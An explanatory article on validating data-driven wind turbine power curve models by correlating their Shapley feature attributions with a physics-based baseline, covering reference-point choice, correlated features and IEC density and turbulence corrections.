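# Checking what a model has learned by comparing its feature attributions with a simple physics-based model

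## Why prediction error is not enough, and what the check compares

Comparing feature attributions with a physics-based model can show whether a machine-learning model predicts well for reasons that fit known physics. A *feature* is one input variable, such as wind speed. A *feature attribution* is the amount one feature contributed to one prediction, in the units of the output. The check computes attributions for the machine-learning model and for a simple model built from physical principles, then measures how closely the two sets agree. *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models* (Letzgus and Müller, 2023) presents the method for models that predict the power output of wind turbines.

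The usual test of a model is its error on data held back from training, but models with nearly the same error can use their inputs in quite different ways. Letzgus and Müller trained ten small neural networks on the same year of data from one turbine, changing only the random numbers from which training started. The test errors averaged 35.67 kilowatts (kW), with a standard deviation of only 0.54 kW, on a turbine rated at 2,000 kW. The *learned strategies*, meaning the ways the networks used their features as far as attributions show it, varied much more. The correlation between a network's attributions and those of the physics-based model ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means that they are unrelated. All ten networks used wind speed in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used air density and, above all, turbulence.

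If dense air mostly arrived with smooth wind in the training year, a model could attribute some of the effect of smooth wind to density and still predict that year almost as well. If dense air arrives with gusty wind the next year, only a model that separated the two effects will still predict well.

The same happens with other kinds of data. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five classification tasks, including recognising spoken letters and photographs. The networks in each pool differed only in random training choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. When two networks with near-best accuracy gave the same answer to the same input, their lists of features with the highest attributions overlapped only in part. On the three tabular datasets, varying the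 starting weights generally gave the least overlap; on the image datasets, the source of randomness mattered less. The researchers caution that differing attributions are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms inside the networks.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. The training procedure and data do not determine which of many equally accurate models results, and those models can behave differently under stress tests. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) holds that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent. It also warns that a model can do well in new conditions by accident, which applies to stress tests too.

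*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, an image classifier with excellent test accuracy that recognised horses mainly by a source tag in the corner of some of the photographs. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's output from car to horse. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

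### Training, validation and test error

Predicting a quantity such as kilowatts from a set of inputs is a *regression* problem. The modeller has n records, each with input values x and a measured output y, and looks for a function f that makes f(x) close to y. Training adjusts f to make the average squared miss as small as possible. The square root of that average is the *root mean squared error*, or RMSE:

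RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ]

Taking the root brings the figure back to kilowatts. RMSE combines the errors on all records into a single number. A model that is off by 40 kW on each of four records has an RMSE of 40 kW, and so does one that gets three records exactly right and is off by 80 kW on the fourth. If the fourth record is the only one from a cold, gusty day, the second model has a specific fault that its RMSE does not show.

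A flexible model can fit the noise in its training records as well as the patterns, so its error on those records can make it look more accurate than it is. Modellers therefore hold some data back. In the wind study, *validation error* is the error on a random fifth of the records from the training year, and *test error* is the error on a separate later year. The validation records are a much easier test than the later year because records arrive every ten minutes. A validation record from 14:10 will usually have neighbours from 14:00 and 14:20 in the training set, taken in much the same weather by the same sensors.

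Testing on a separate year introduces *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Chokhachian, Joseph and Ding (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications*, measured its effect on prediction error at a wind farm of 66 turbines, always testing on turbines left out of training. With output on a scale from 0 to 100, their most accurate method had an RMSE of 3.24 when the test data came from the training year and 3.43 when they came from the following year. On a cluster of seven turbines more than 2.2 kilometres from the rest, the error in that following year was 4.49. The experiment cannot rule out that part of this last increase arose because those seven turbines are hard to predict in any year. Instruments can change between years as well as weather. Engineers reported sensor drift on four of the farm's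 turbines in the second year, and Chokhachian and colleagues dropped those records from the evaluation.

A test year catches some of this, but it cannot cover conditions that occurred in neither the training year nor the test year. An operator with only a few months of data has no test year.

### How wind becomes power

Wind power suits the check because the basic physics fits on one line. In one second, a column of air as long as the wind speed v passes through the area A that the rotor sweeps. If the air has density ρ, the column has mass ρAv, and each kilogram carries kinetic energy ½v². Multiplying the two gives the power of the wind:

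P_wind = ½ρAv³

The power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a small increase in speed adds a lot of power. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a wind of 8 metres per second (m/s) carries about 307 watts through each square metre, while a wind of 9 m/s carries 437 watts, or 42% more. Density has a much smaller effect, since air that is 5% denser carries 5% more power.

A turbine extracts only a share of this power, the *power coefficient* c_p, so its output is ½ρAv³ × c_p. The coefficient depends on the ratio of blade-tip speed to wind speed and on the pitch angle of the blades. Albert Betz showed in 1919 that no turbine in open flow can extract more than 16/27 of the wind's power, about 59%. At their best, large turbines reach 75 to 80% of that limit, or a c_p of roughly 0.44 to 0.47.

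A *power curve* plots a turbine's output against wind speed. It has four operating regions. Letzgus and Müller divided the curve for their turbines at the approximate speeds below.

| Region | Wind speed | Behaviour of the turbine |
|---|---|---|
| I, below cut-in | under 4 m/s | The wind is too weak to get the rotor going, and output is zero |
| II, rising | 4 to 12 m/s | c_p reaches its maximum and output climbs steeply |
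| III, rated | 12 to 25 m/s | The blades pitch away from their best angle and hold output at the generator's limit |
| IV, shut down | above 25 m/s | The turbine stops for safety |

Even in region II, the power curve is only roughly cubic. Turbine efficiency can make the real curve deviate from the cubic law, so *UniWind* (2026), a forecasting system with a built-in power curve, fits the exponent to data instead of fixing it at three.

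Real measurements scatter around the curve, partly because air density varies and partly because wind speed changes within each ten-minute interval. *Turbulence intensity*, the standard deviation of wind speed over ten minutes divided by the mean, measures the second effect. A wind that blows at 6 m/s for half the interval and 10 m/s for the other half has a mean speed of 8 m/s and a turbulence intensity of 0.25. The average of the two cubed speeds is 608, compared with 512 for a steady 8 m/s wind, so the gusty wind carries 19% more power. Near rated speed, the effect on output reverses because gusts above rated speed add no output, while lulls still reduce it.

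These relations imply that a model should have learned that denser air raises output in region II and has no effect on it well inside region III. A model can get this wrong and still have a low RMSE, because wind speed accounts for most of the variation in output.

### Four turbines and six models

Letzgus and Müller used public records from four 2-megawatt turbines, which they label A to D, at one site. According to *Description of the SCADA dataset of the EDP onshore wind farm* (2026), the site is in Portugal, and the records cover 2016 and 2017 at ten-minute intervals, with about 417,000 rows. A turbine's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system logs its sensor readings.

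Letzgus and Müller removed incomplete records, periods without production, and periods when the operator had stopped or throttled a turbine. This left about 50,000 records per turbine, half the original number. They used one year for training and validation and the other for testing. Removing periods without production also removed most of regions I and IV, so the comparison mostly covers the rising part of the curve and the plateau.

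Each model has three inputs: wind speed, air density and turbulence intensity. A turbine logs dozens of other signals, and some would probably lower the error. Letzgus and Müller kept to three so that the data-driven models and the physics-based one would work from the same information. The latter is the *baseline model*, which takes the manufacturer's power curve and corrects it for density and turbulence by the method of an international standard. It needs no training. The five data-driven models are these:

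- Piecewise linear regression cuts the wind-speed range into six segments and fits a linear formula in each.
- Piecewise polynomial regression uses the same segments, with polynomials up to the third degree.
- A random forest averages the predictions of 100 decision trees.
- The small neural network has two layers of three neurons.
- The large neural network has three layers, of 100, 100 and 50 neurons.

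Their test errors, in kilowatts, were as follows. For the forest and the networks, each figure is a mean over ten training runs.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 53.52 | 37.19 | 42.27 | 42.08 | 43.77 |
| Piecewise linear | 37.51 | 34.70 | 34.99 | 39.35 | 36.63 |
| Random forest | 36.67 | 34.16 | 34.52 | 36.73 | 35.52 |
| Piecewise polynomial | 35.86 | 34.17 | 34.32 | 36.97 | 35.33 |
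| Small neural network | 35.67 | 32.89 | 32.76 | 36.46 | 34.45 |
| Large neural network | 34.50 | 32.73 | 31.79 | 35.52 | 33.64 |

The figures in the baseline row are slightly off because the baseline model's turbulence correction contained a small mistake. Letzgus acknowledges the mistake in a note released with the code (*XAI4WindPowerCurves*, under the account name sltzgs) and states that all the reported observations remain valid.

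The large network's mean error is 23% lower than the baseline model's, so learning from data helps. The gain varies a lot by turbine, from 19 kW on A to less than 5 kW on B. The choice among the five data-driven models matters much less. The best and worst differ by 3 kW on average, or 0.15% of the turbine's rated power. On turbine B, the large network's error is 0.16 kW lower than the small one's, which is less than the small network's error varies between training runs.

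The large network has the lowest test error in every column, so someone choosing by test error would always pick it. *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models* (Letzgus, 2022), an earlier study of two turbines, found that these large networks had the lowest test errors but also differed most from the physics-based strategy. In the four-turbine study, however, the large network agreed poorly with the baseline model on turbine A but was among the models that agreed best on turbine B. Size and test error are therefore poor guides to a model's strategy, which has to be measured separately.

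### The check in four steps

1. **Train.** The modeller fits the data-driven models in the usual way and records their errors. Nothing about training has to change.

2. **Attribute.** The modeller computes feature attributions for the data-driven model and for the baseline model, on the same data points and relative to the same *reference point*, the input values that stand in for "absent" features. Letzgus and Müller use Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the others. For each model this gives one *attribution profile* per feature, the list of that feature's attributions across the whole set of data points.

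3. **Correlate.** For each feature, the modeller correlates the data-driven model's profile with the baseline model's. High correlation for air density, for instance, means that density adds to predicted power at the same data points in both models. A weighted average over the features gives the *agreement score*, which Letzgus and Müller write as R²_phys.

4. **Read the score beside the error.** Every candidate model now has two numbers, and the modeller can plot it as a point with error on one axis and agreement on the other. The baseline model is the least accurate model in the table above, so copying it perfectly would be a poor goal. Letzgus and Müller use the score to reject models that agree badly with it, and then weigh error against agreement among the rest.

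## Feature attributions and the reference point they depend on

The second step of the check splits each prediction into one attribution per feature. This is easy for a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, such as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Moving feature 1 from a reference value x̃₁ to its actual value x₁ changes the output by w₁(x₁ − x̃₁), whatever the value of feature 2, so this change is feature 1's attribution. The weight w₁ is the model's *sensitivity* to feature 1, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. In this model, the sensitivity is the same at every data point, while the attribution depends on how far the feature is from its reference value.

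Even this simple case needs a reference value. Anyone who credits feature 1 with w₁x₁ has assumed a reference of zero, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline*. ("Baseline" in that title means the reference point, not a physics-based model.)

Wind power is harder to split between wind speed and air density because density multiplies the cube of wind speed. Extra density adds more power in a strong wind than in a light one, so its contribution depends on the wind speed used to calculate it. Shapley values handle this by averaging density's contribution across different wind speeds.

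### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the gain is the change in the prediction. The calculation starts with every feature at its reference value, then switches the features to their actual values one at a time and measures how much the prediction changes at each switch. That change depends on which features have already been switched, so the calculation averages each feature's change over all possible orders.

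As a formula, the Shapley value φᵢ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S) ]

- N is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one.
- x_S is the input with the features in S at their actual values and all others at their reference values. In x_{S∪{i}}, feature i has its actual value too.
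- The second bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i joins the features in S.
- The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial: 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.

With wind speed, density and turbulence as the features, density can come first (weight 1/3), after wind speed alone (1/6), after turbulence alone (1/6) or after both (1/3). The calculation needs the model's output for 2³ = 8 inputs per data point, and each extra feature doubles that number. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for most problems at 15 to 20 features, beyond which modellers have to approximate.

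In any single order, the changes add up to the whole difference between the output at the reference point and the output at the data point. Their averages must do the same. This property is *completeness*:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N = f(x) − f(x̃)

where x̃ is the reference point. Letzgus and Müller print the right-hand side as f(x) alone, which is correct only if the model's output at the reference point is zero. Completeness is what allows an engineer to read an attribution in kilowatts. Sensitivities do not have this property.

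Shapley values have other useful properties. A feature the model does not use gets an attribution of zero. The attributions for an average of several models, such as the trees in a random forest, are the averages of the individual models' attributions. Changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, prove that under minor technical conditions only the version with a single reference point combines these three properties with two more: it treats interchangeable features alike, and if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its attribution. The proof takes the reference point as given, so the user still has to choose one.

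### A worked example

Take the wind-power formula without its constants, f(ρ, v) = ρv³. The data point has density ρ = 1.2 and wind speed v = 10, and the reference point has density 1.1 and wind speed 4. With two features, the calculation needs four outputs:

| Density | Wind speed | Output ρv³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (reference) | 4 (reference) | 70.4 |
| 1.2 (actual) | 4 (reference) | 76.8 |
| 1.1 (reference) | 10 (actual) | 1,100 |
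| 1.2 (actual) | 10 (actual) | 1,200 |

If density switches first, it adds 76.8 − 70.4 = 6.4. If it switches second, when the wind speed is already 10, it adds 1,200 − 1,100 = 100. Density's attribution is the average, 53.2. Wind speed adds 1,029.6 if it switches first and 1,123.2 if it switches second, so its attribution is 1,076.4. The two attributions sum to 1,129.6, which equals 1,200 − 70.4, as completeness requires.

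Other reference points give the same data point quite different attributions:

| Reference density | Reference wind speed | Attribution of density | Attribution of wind speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 | 53.2 | 1,076.4 | 1,129.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 0 | 585.6 | 585.6 |

Relative to a reference point of zero, air density and wind speed get equal credit, because power is zero if either is zero. This is correct but of little use to an engineer, since turbines always run in air. In the last row, density equals its reference value, so it gets no credit.

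The same steps with letters instead of numbers give the general result for a reference point (ρ₀, v₀):

φ_ρ = ½(ρ − ρ₀)(v³ + v₀³)

φ_v = ½(ρ + ρ₀)(v³ − v₀³)

The first line shows that density's attribution grows with wind speed as well as with density. With a reference point of density 1.1 and wind speed 4 m/s, a density of 1.2 gets an attribution of 14.0 at 6 m/s and 53.2 at 10 m/s. Because both models' density attributions depend on wind speed, the correlation between their density profiles can be higher.

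### The reference point is part of the question

All three rows of the table are correct, but each explains the output of 1,200 relative to a different reference value (70.4, zero or 614.4). Letzgus, Wagner and their co-authors argue that users of regression models should state this comparison explicitly. They give the example of an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for 1,100. Relative to two bids of zero, the Shapley values are 650 for the higher bidder and 450 for the lower one, since either bid alone would have raised the price far above zero. But a seller who values the item at 1,000 wants to know who brought in the extra 100. Relative to two bids of 1,000, the Shapley values are 100 for the higher bidder and zero for the lower one.

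Mamalakis and colleagues found the same effect in a climate problem. They trained a neural network on simulated maps of surface temperature, one map per year. From each map the network had to predict the global mean temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases and volcanoes, ignoring natural variation such as El Niño. For one simulation of 2022, the network's prediction was 15.4°C. They attributed this prediction to the regions of the map, relative to four reference maps:

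| Reference map | Output for the reference map | Sum of attributions | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Mainly the zone between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

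The Himalayas matter a great deal in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not in explaining why the Earth is warmer than 0°C. Mamalakis and colleagues ran the analysis with two attribution methods, and for any one reference map the results were almost identical. They think this is partly because their network is simple. In this case, at least, the choice of reference mattered far more than the choice of method.

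### The reference point used in the check

To study a model's overall strategy, Letzgus and Müller use a reference point where every feature has its lowest value in the training data. They rescale each feature to run from 0 at its training minimum to 1 at its maximum, so the reference point is zero on every rescaled input. It is not zero in physical units. The reference air density is the lowest in the training year, and the reference wind speed is probably close to cut-in, because they had removed periods without production.

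This choice has practical advantages. The turbine produces almost nothing in the lightest winds, so the attributions account for nearly all of the predicted power. Their signs are also easy to check. No training record has an air density below the reference value, so density should get a positive attribution in region II and roughly zero well inside region III. Most earlier wind studies used the mean of the training data as the reference point, which leads even a sound model to give density a negative attribution whenever the air is thinner than average. Finally, a plot of the attributions against wind speed resembles a power curve, which wind engineers are used to reading.

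The data-driven model and the baseline model must use the same reference point. Suppose two analysts study the same model, f = ρv³, on records with a density of 1.15. Both use a reference wind speed of 4 m/s, but one uses a reference density of 1.1 and the other uses 1.2. The first analyst gets density attributions of 7.0 at 6 m/s and 26.6 at 10 m/s. The second gets −7.0 and −26.6. The two profiles have a correlation of −1, although they come from the same model.

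Changing the reference point can have a similar effect on trained networks. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) studied neural operators, which are networks that take a whole field of values as input. In one test problem, fluid flows through a porous material, and the input is the material's permeability at each point. They computed attributions relative to zero permeability and then to the average permeability of each sample. The median correlation between the two sets was −0.24. On a second problem, in which a substance diffuses through a medium that also absorbs it, the correlation was −0.02.

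The difference comes from the physics of the flow problem. A cell with zero permeability blocks the fluid, so with zero as the reference, the cells around the point of interest get most of the credit for letting fluid reach it. With average permeability as the reference, fluid can flow everywhere, and cells across the whole field contribute. Stiller and colleagues also measured how well the attributions predicted the network's output when only some cells had their actual values. This common test of quality showed no meaningful difference between the reference points, so it would not have revealed the problem. They advise reporting the reference point with every set of attributions, and using a mean where zero is not a physically valid value, as with permeability and density.

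### Recovering a known power loss

The training minimum is a poor reference point for a different task, which is to explain why a turbine produced less than expected at a particular time. Letzgus and Müller tested this with *yaw misalignment*, the angle between the wind and the direction the rotor faces. They added the angle to the small neural network as a fourth feature. Then they altered the data by adding random misalignments of up to 15° and, below rated wind speed, multiplying the turbine's output by the cube of the angle's cosine. This reduces output by 1.1% at 5°, 4.5% at 10° and 9.9% at 15°. Since they had created the loss themselves, they could compare it with the attribution that the yaw feature received. (The formula they print for the true loss, cos³ times the output, gives the power that remains. The loss is 1 − cos³ times the original output.)

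The three reference points compared were the training minimum, the training mean and an "informed" one that changes with the wind speed. The informed reference point sets density and turbulence to their expected values at the measured wind speed, and sets misalignment to zero. Only the informed one recovered the loss well. The other two gave yaw attributions that were clearly the wrong size.

A simplified turbine shows why. Let its output be P(v) × cos³θ, where P(v) is the power curve and θ is the misalignment. Relative to perfect alignment and a wind speed v₀, the Shapley value of misalignment is

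φ_θ = −½(1 − cos³θ)(P(v) + P(v₀))

A turbine that would produce 1,000 kW when aligned loses 99 kW at 15° of misalignment. If v₀ is the lowest wind speed in the data, P(v₀) is close to zero and the formula gives a loss of only 49 kW, because it averages the loss at the measured wind speed with the loss at v₀, where there is hardly any power to lose. If v₀ equals the measured wind speed, the formula gives the full 99 kW. The mean is also a poor reference point because average misalignment is greater than zero, which makes a perfectly aligned turbine appear to gain power from its alignment.

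Letzgus and Müller then used the informed reference point to examine two records with the same wind speed. In February the turbine produced about 40 kW more than the network's power curve for average conditions, and in September it produced roughly 100 kW less. The attributions revealed a fault in the February record, when the rotor was badly misaligned but favourable air more than made up for the lost power. The September shortfall came from the weather. An operator who measures yaw can check the angle directly, but the same method could apply to causes that are harder to monitor on their own, such as interactions between turbines. The method can find only effects that the model has learned correctly.

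Attributions that equal a physical loss are less necessary for this check, because it compares two models and the minimum reference point mixes light and strong winds in the same way for both.

### Combinations that never occur

The calculation feeds eight inputs to a three-feature model, and only one is certain to be a real record. Six mix actual and reference values, and the last is the reference point itself, which may not match any record. The training minimum, for example, pairs the lowest wind speed with the lowest turbulence intensity. Turbulence intensity has mean wind speed in its denominator, so it tends to be high in light winds, and the two minimums may never have occurred together at the turbine.

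Training does little to constrain a flexible model's output for such inputs, so two networks can agree closely on every real record but differ on the mixtures, and therefore receive different attributions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit of Shapley methods, warns that this can make attributions misleading when features are highly correlated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that recent versions of widely used software replace features independently by default, which can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features.

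The alternative is to fill in absent features with values that tend to occur alongside the ones present. This gives *conditional* Shapley values. They avoid the impossible mixtures, but they answer a different question. Imagine a turbine with two wind sensors that always show the same reading. Three models each predict 100 kW per metre per second: one uses the first sensor, one uses the second, and one uses the average of the two. Their predictions are identical on every record. When the average reading is 7 m/s and the current one is 10 m/s, the attributions in kilowatts are these:

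| Model uses | Independent replacement: sensor 1, sensor 2 | Conditional replacement: sensor 1, sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |
| Sensor 2 | 0, 300 | 150, 150 |
| The average | 150, 150 | 150, 150 |

Independent replacement shows which sensor each model uses because it tests the model on inputs where the sensors disagree, although they have never done so. Conditional replacement uses only inputs where the sensors agree, so it cannot tell the models apart. It also gives non-zero attribution to a sensor that the model ignores. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi observed that the other seven still received non-zero conditional attributions.

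Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all uses, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on inputs that never arise and can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favours the conditional version, arguing that the other approaches overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics.

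A comparison of learned strategies should depend on how the model calculates its output from the features. The check is meant to find faults such as a model that has learned to use turbulence where it should use density. Conditional attributions would partly hide this fault if the two features were correlated. They are also hard to estimate from continuous measurements. If a record shares none of its exact values with any other record, fixing any one feature leaves only that record to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar records avoids this, but the result depends on how similar the records have to be.

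Another option is to keep replacing features independently but average the attributions over many reference points. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (Southam, Fan and Li, 2026) does this for a network that forecasts wind power a day ahead, using 5,000 background samples and a gradient-based method related to the Shapley value. Averaging removes the dependence on a single chosen point, and the attributions then explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction.

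Correlated features can make attributions arbitrary even when the reference point is good. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second copy adds no information, yet many attribution methods divide the credit between the two arbitrarily. Something similar could happen if an operator added temperature to the wind models, because density is calculated from temperature, pressure and humidity. One remedy is to add up the attributions of features that carry the same information. Białek and others did this with the temperature-related features in a study of Warsaw's district heating network, described by Southam and colleagues. In the sensor example, the sum is 300 kW for all three models under either kind of replacement.

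## The physics-based baseline model and its own errors

The check judges a data-driven model against the baseline model's attributions, so an error in the baseline can lower the score of a good model or raise the score of a bad one. Letzgus and Müller built their baseline from a manufacturer's power curve, with corrections for air density and turbulence. Both corrections follow IEC 61400-12-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for measuring wind turbine performance.

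### The manufacturer's power curve

A manufacturer's power curve gives a turbine's expected output at each wind speed under standard conditions. Full-size turbines do not fit in wind tunnels, so engineers measure these curves outdoors, at a particular air density and level of turbulence. Correcting a curve for other conditions requires knowing the original density and turbulence, but Saint-Drenan, Besseau and colleagues (2019) report in *A parametric model for wind turbine power curves incorporating environmental conditions* that published curves often omit them. A wrong guess about density causes a modest error. If the curve is valid for air at 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre and the modeller assumes 1.2, predicted power on the rising part of the curve is off by about 2%.

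The examples below use a simplified 2,000 kW turbine. In steady wind and air of density 1.2 kg/m³, it produces nothing below 4 m/s. Between 4 and 12 m/s, its output is proportional to the cube of wind speed, reaching 2,000 kW at 12 m/s and staying there at higher speeds. At 10 m/s it produces 1,157 kW.

### The density correction

The standard corrects for density by changing the wind speed rather than the power:

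v_ρ = v × (ρ / ρ_mean)^(1/3)

Here v is the measured wind speed, ρ the measured density, and ρ_mean the density for which the power curve is valid. The cube root appears because power depends on ρv³. Wind at speed v in air of density ρ carries the same power as wind at speed v_ρ in air of density ρ_mean, so the modeller can look up v_ρ on the curve.

A 10 m/s wind with an air density of 1.1 kg/m³ has the same effect as a 9.71 m/s wind at the mean density of 1.2 kg/m³. The simplified turbine then produces 1,061 kW instead of 1,157 kW, a loss of 8.3%, which matches the percentage drop in density. Saint-Drenan and colleagues give a density range for Germany of 1.1 kg/m³ in summer to 1.3 kg/m³ in winter. At 1.3 kg/m³, the same 10 m/s wind is equivalent to 10.27 m/s.

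Adjusting the speed also gives the right answer at rated power. A wind of 15 m/s in the thin air acts like 14.57 m/s, which is still above rated speed, so the prediction stays at 2,000 kW. Multiplying the power by the density ratio would have given 1,833 kW, a loss that a real turbine avoids by adjusting the pitch of its blades.

### The turbulence correction

A ten-minute record contains a mean wind speed, but the turbine responds to the changing wind within those ten minutes. The correction needs a *zero-turbulence power curve*, P₀(v), which gives the output in perfectly steady wind. It assumes that wind speeds within the interval follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution n(v) with the measured mean and standard deviation, and averages the curve over that distribution:

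P_sim = ∫ P₀(v) n(v) dv

The calculation weights the output at each wind speed by how often that speed occurs, then adds up the results. This assumes that the turbine follows the steady curve from moment to moment. Saint-Drenan and colleagues justify the simplification on the grounds that most of the variation in wind speed takes place over a minute or more, while even a large turbine can speed up or slow down its rotor within a few seconds.

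Where power follows the cube of wind speed, the average has a simple form. Write the wind speed as v̄(1 + TI × z), where v̄ is the mean, TI is the turbulence intensity and z is a standard Gaussian variable. The average of z is 0, the average of z² is 1 and the average of z³ is 0, so

average of v³ = v̄³ (1 + 3TI²)

Average turbulence intensity at a site is typically between 0.05 and 0.15, according to Saint-Drenan and colleagues. The formula gives an increase in mean power of 0.75% at 0.05, 3% at 0.10 and 6.75% at 0.15. Because the increase depends on the square of turbulence intensity, a sensor that reads 0.18 when the true value is 0.15 raises the predicted increase from 6.75% to 9.7%. Letzgus and Müller took turbulence from sensors on the turbines themselves and adjusted the values to match the distribution at a nearby measuring mast.

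Close to rated speed, the cubic formula no longer applies. Averaging the simplified turbine's curve at a turbulence intensity of 0.15 gives these outputs:

| Mean wind speed (m/s) | Steady wind (kW) | Turbulent wind (kW) | Change (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 593 | 632 | +40 |
| 10 | 1,157 | 1,200 | +43 |
| 11 | 1,541 | 1,486 | −54 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 1,703 | −297 |
| 14 | 2,000 | 1,919 | −81 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 1,979 | −21 |

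Gusts raise the average power at 8 m/s, where the curve gets steeper as the wind rises. At the rated speed of 12 m/s, only lulls affect the average, and they lower it. At 16 m/s, only the rare lulls that bring the wind below 12 m/s have an effect. The effect is by far the largest at rated speed. Saint-Drenan and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled a 2-megawatt turbine with an 80-metre rotor. A real curve bends more gradually at rated speed than this one, which would make the loss there smaller.

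Nobody can measure P₀ directly because outdoor wind is never perfectly steady, so the modeller has to work backwards from the published curve. *The Power Curve Working Group's assessment of wind turbine power performance prediction methods* (Lee, Stuart and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The modeller starts with a trial curve that has zero output below cut-in, a constant power coefficient on the rising part and constant output above rated speed, then averages it at the turbulence intensity for which the published curve is valid. If the result has the same cut-in speed, maximum power and maximum power coefficient as the published curve, the modeller accepts the trial curve as P₀. Otherwise, the modeller adjusts it and tries again, up to three times.

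The published curve already includes the effect of some turbulence, so adding the full effect would count part of it twice. The standard's method therefore applies only the difference between two simulated averages. Suppose the published curve is valid for a turbulence intensity of 0.10 and gives 1,800 kW at 12 m/s. The simplified turbine averages 1,789 kW at an intensity of 0.10 and 1,703 kW at 0.15. When the measured intensity is 0.15, the corrected prediction is 1,800 + 1,703 − 1,789 = 1,714 kW.

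The two corrections can have opposite effects. For a 10 m/s wind with an air density of 1.1 kg/m³ and a turbulence intensity of 0.15, the density correction lowers the simplified turbine's output from 1,157 to 1,061 kW. Averaging over the gusts then raises it to 1,113 kW.

### What a usable baseline model needs

A baseline model should use the same inputs as the models it is used to check. If it left out turbulence, its attribution for turbulence would be zero at every data point, and the correlation with another model's turbulence attributions could not be calculated. The standard also has corrections for differences in wind speed and direction across the height of the rotor, but Letzgus and Müller left these out because they require wind measurements at several heights.

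The baseline model should also not be fitted to the data used to train the other models. Otherwise the baseline and a trained model could learn the same fault, such as a wind sensor that reads too high in cold weather, and their agreement would look like evidence that the trained model had learned the physics correctly. A fitted baseline would also change with the training data, so models trained on different months would be compared with different baselines.

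Making the baseline model independent of the training data can reduce its accuracy. In the earlier study of two turbines, Letzgus calculated the power curve, the average density and the zero-turbulence curve from each turbine's training data. This model had test errors of 43.60 kW on turbine A and 35.40 kW on turbine B. The later baseline model, which used the manufacturer's curve, had errors of 53.52 kW and 37.19 kW on the turbines labelled A and B. The data-driven models had similar errors in both studies, so the labels probably refer to the same machines. If so, much of the later model's large error on turbine A may come from a mismatch between that turbine and the manufacturer's curve, although other differences between the two versions could contribute.

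The baseline's predictive accuracy matters less here than whether it gets the direction of each effect right, including the reversal of the turbulence effect near rated speed. Field measurements support this reversal. *Impact of inflow conditions and turbine placement* (Vratsinis, Marini and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 13 months of data from a wind farm in the Belgian North Sea. In the front row, turbulence was associated with higher output than the manufacturer's curve predicts at 0.36 to 0.84 times rated wind speed, and with lower output above that. In the table above, the effect changes sign between 10 and 11 m/s, or 0.83 to 0.92 times rated speed.

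The modeller should know where the baseline model is unreliable, to avoid blaming a data-driven model for every disagreement there. Scientists know the exact equations of some systems and can compute reference attributions from them, but they can't do this for wind turbines.

Letzgus and Müller call their baseline model "physics-informed", but it should not be confused with a *physics-informed neural network*. Such networks learn from data, but their training also penalises them for breaking a known equation, so the physics changes what they learn. The baseline model is used only for comparison after training. Letzgus and Müller suggest using the check to evaluate physics-informed networks too. Agreement between a network's attributions and the baseline's would then be weaker evidence that the network had learned the physics from the data, particularly if its training used the same equations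 as the baseline model.

### Abrupt attributions near cut-in

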